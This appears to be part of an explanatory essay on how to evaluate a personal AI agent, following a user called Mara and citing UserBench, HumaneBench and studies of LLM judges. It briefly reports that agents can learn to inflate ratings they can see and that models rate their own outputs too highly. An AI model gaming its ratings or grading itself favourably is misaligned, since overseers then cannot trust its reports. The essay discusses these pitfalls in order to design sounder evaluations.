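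*UserBench* (2025), by Cheng Qian and colleagues, gets closer to Mara's situation. Its simulated users start with vague requests and reveal their travel preferences gradually, often indirectly. Even the best models in the original tests uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking, though those models are now old. A low score is a bad sign, because an agent can hardly plan around a preference it never discovered. But a high score shows only that the agent satisfied a list of preferences the designers wrote, and even a list Mara wrote herself might be wrong.

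The organisation Building Humane Technology released HumaneBench, a test for chatbots, in 2025. It presents a chatbot with hundreds of realistic situations, and other language models judge whether the replies respect principles such as protecting the user's well-being and attention. The test can detect a chatbot that urges a tired person to keep talking. It takes far less time than a trial, and developers can run it on every new version. But it doesn't measure how the replies affect people over time, and replies that look caring individually may become irritating or create dependence after a month of daily use.

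### Who sees the ratings

A rating that the agent has learned from is no longer an independent test of it. Mara could have her phone randomly set aside a fifth of her answers where the agent can't read them. If she rates the agent's days 8.5 in the answers it sees and 7 in the hidden ones, it has probably learned something about when or how to ask. Someone other than the agent's developer should hold the hidden answers, especially if the developer wants to advertise the result.

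OpenAI planned to use its Sora polls partly to offer people changes to their feeds. The ranking signals it listed for the feed did not include the poll answers, although the list may have been incomplete. Using the answers to improve the feed would have been sensible, but OpenAI would then have needed a separate set of answers to test whether the feed had improved.

Hidden ratings also become less reliable as a test if a developer keeps consulting them. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of an agent that are all equally good, and the chance error in each version's average rating has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the top-rated version will appear about 0.56 points better than it is. The company has to test that version again on people whose ratings were not used to choose it.

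Mara may answer more honestly if she knows who will read her ratings. If her sister could see them, she might give every day they spent together a 9. The company can calculate an average without knowing her name or which family outings she disliked.

Letting the agent grade itself would be cheaper than any of these methods, and language models can be decent judges of text. In a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tend to rate their own writing more highly than people think it deserves.

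An agent that wrongly thinks Mara loves karaoke will book a karaoke night and then give itself a high score for the same reason. A different model might not share that belief, but it wouldn't know how the evening went either. The agent can check for itself that the trains connect and that the plan fits her budget, but it has to ask her whether she enjoyed the singing.
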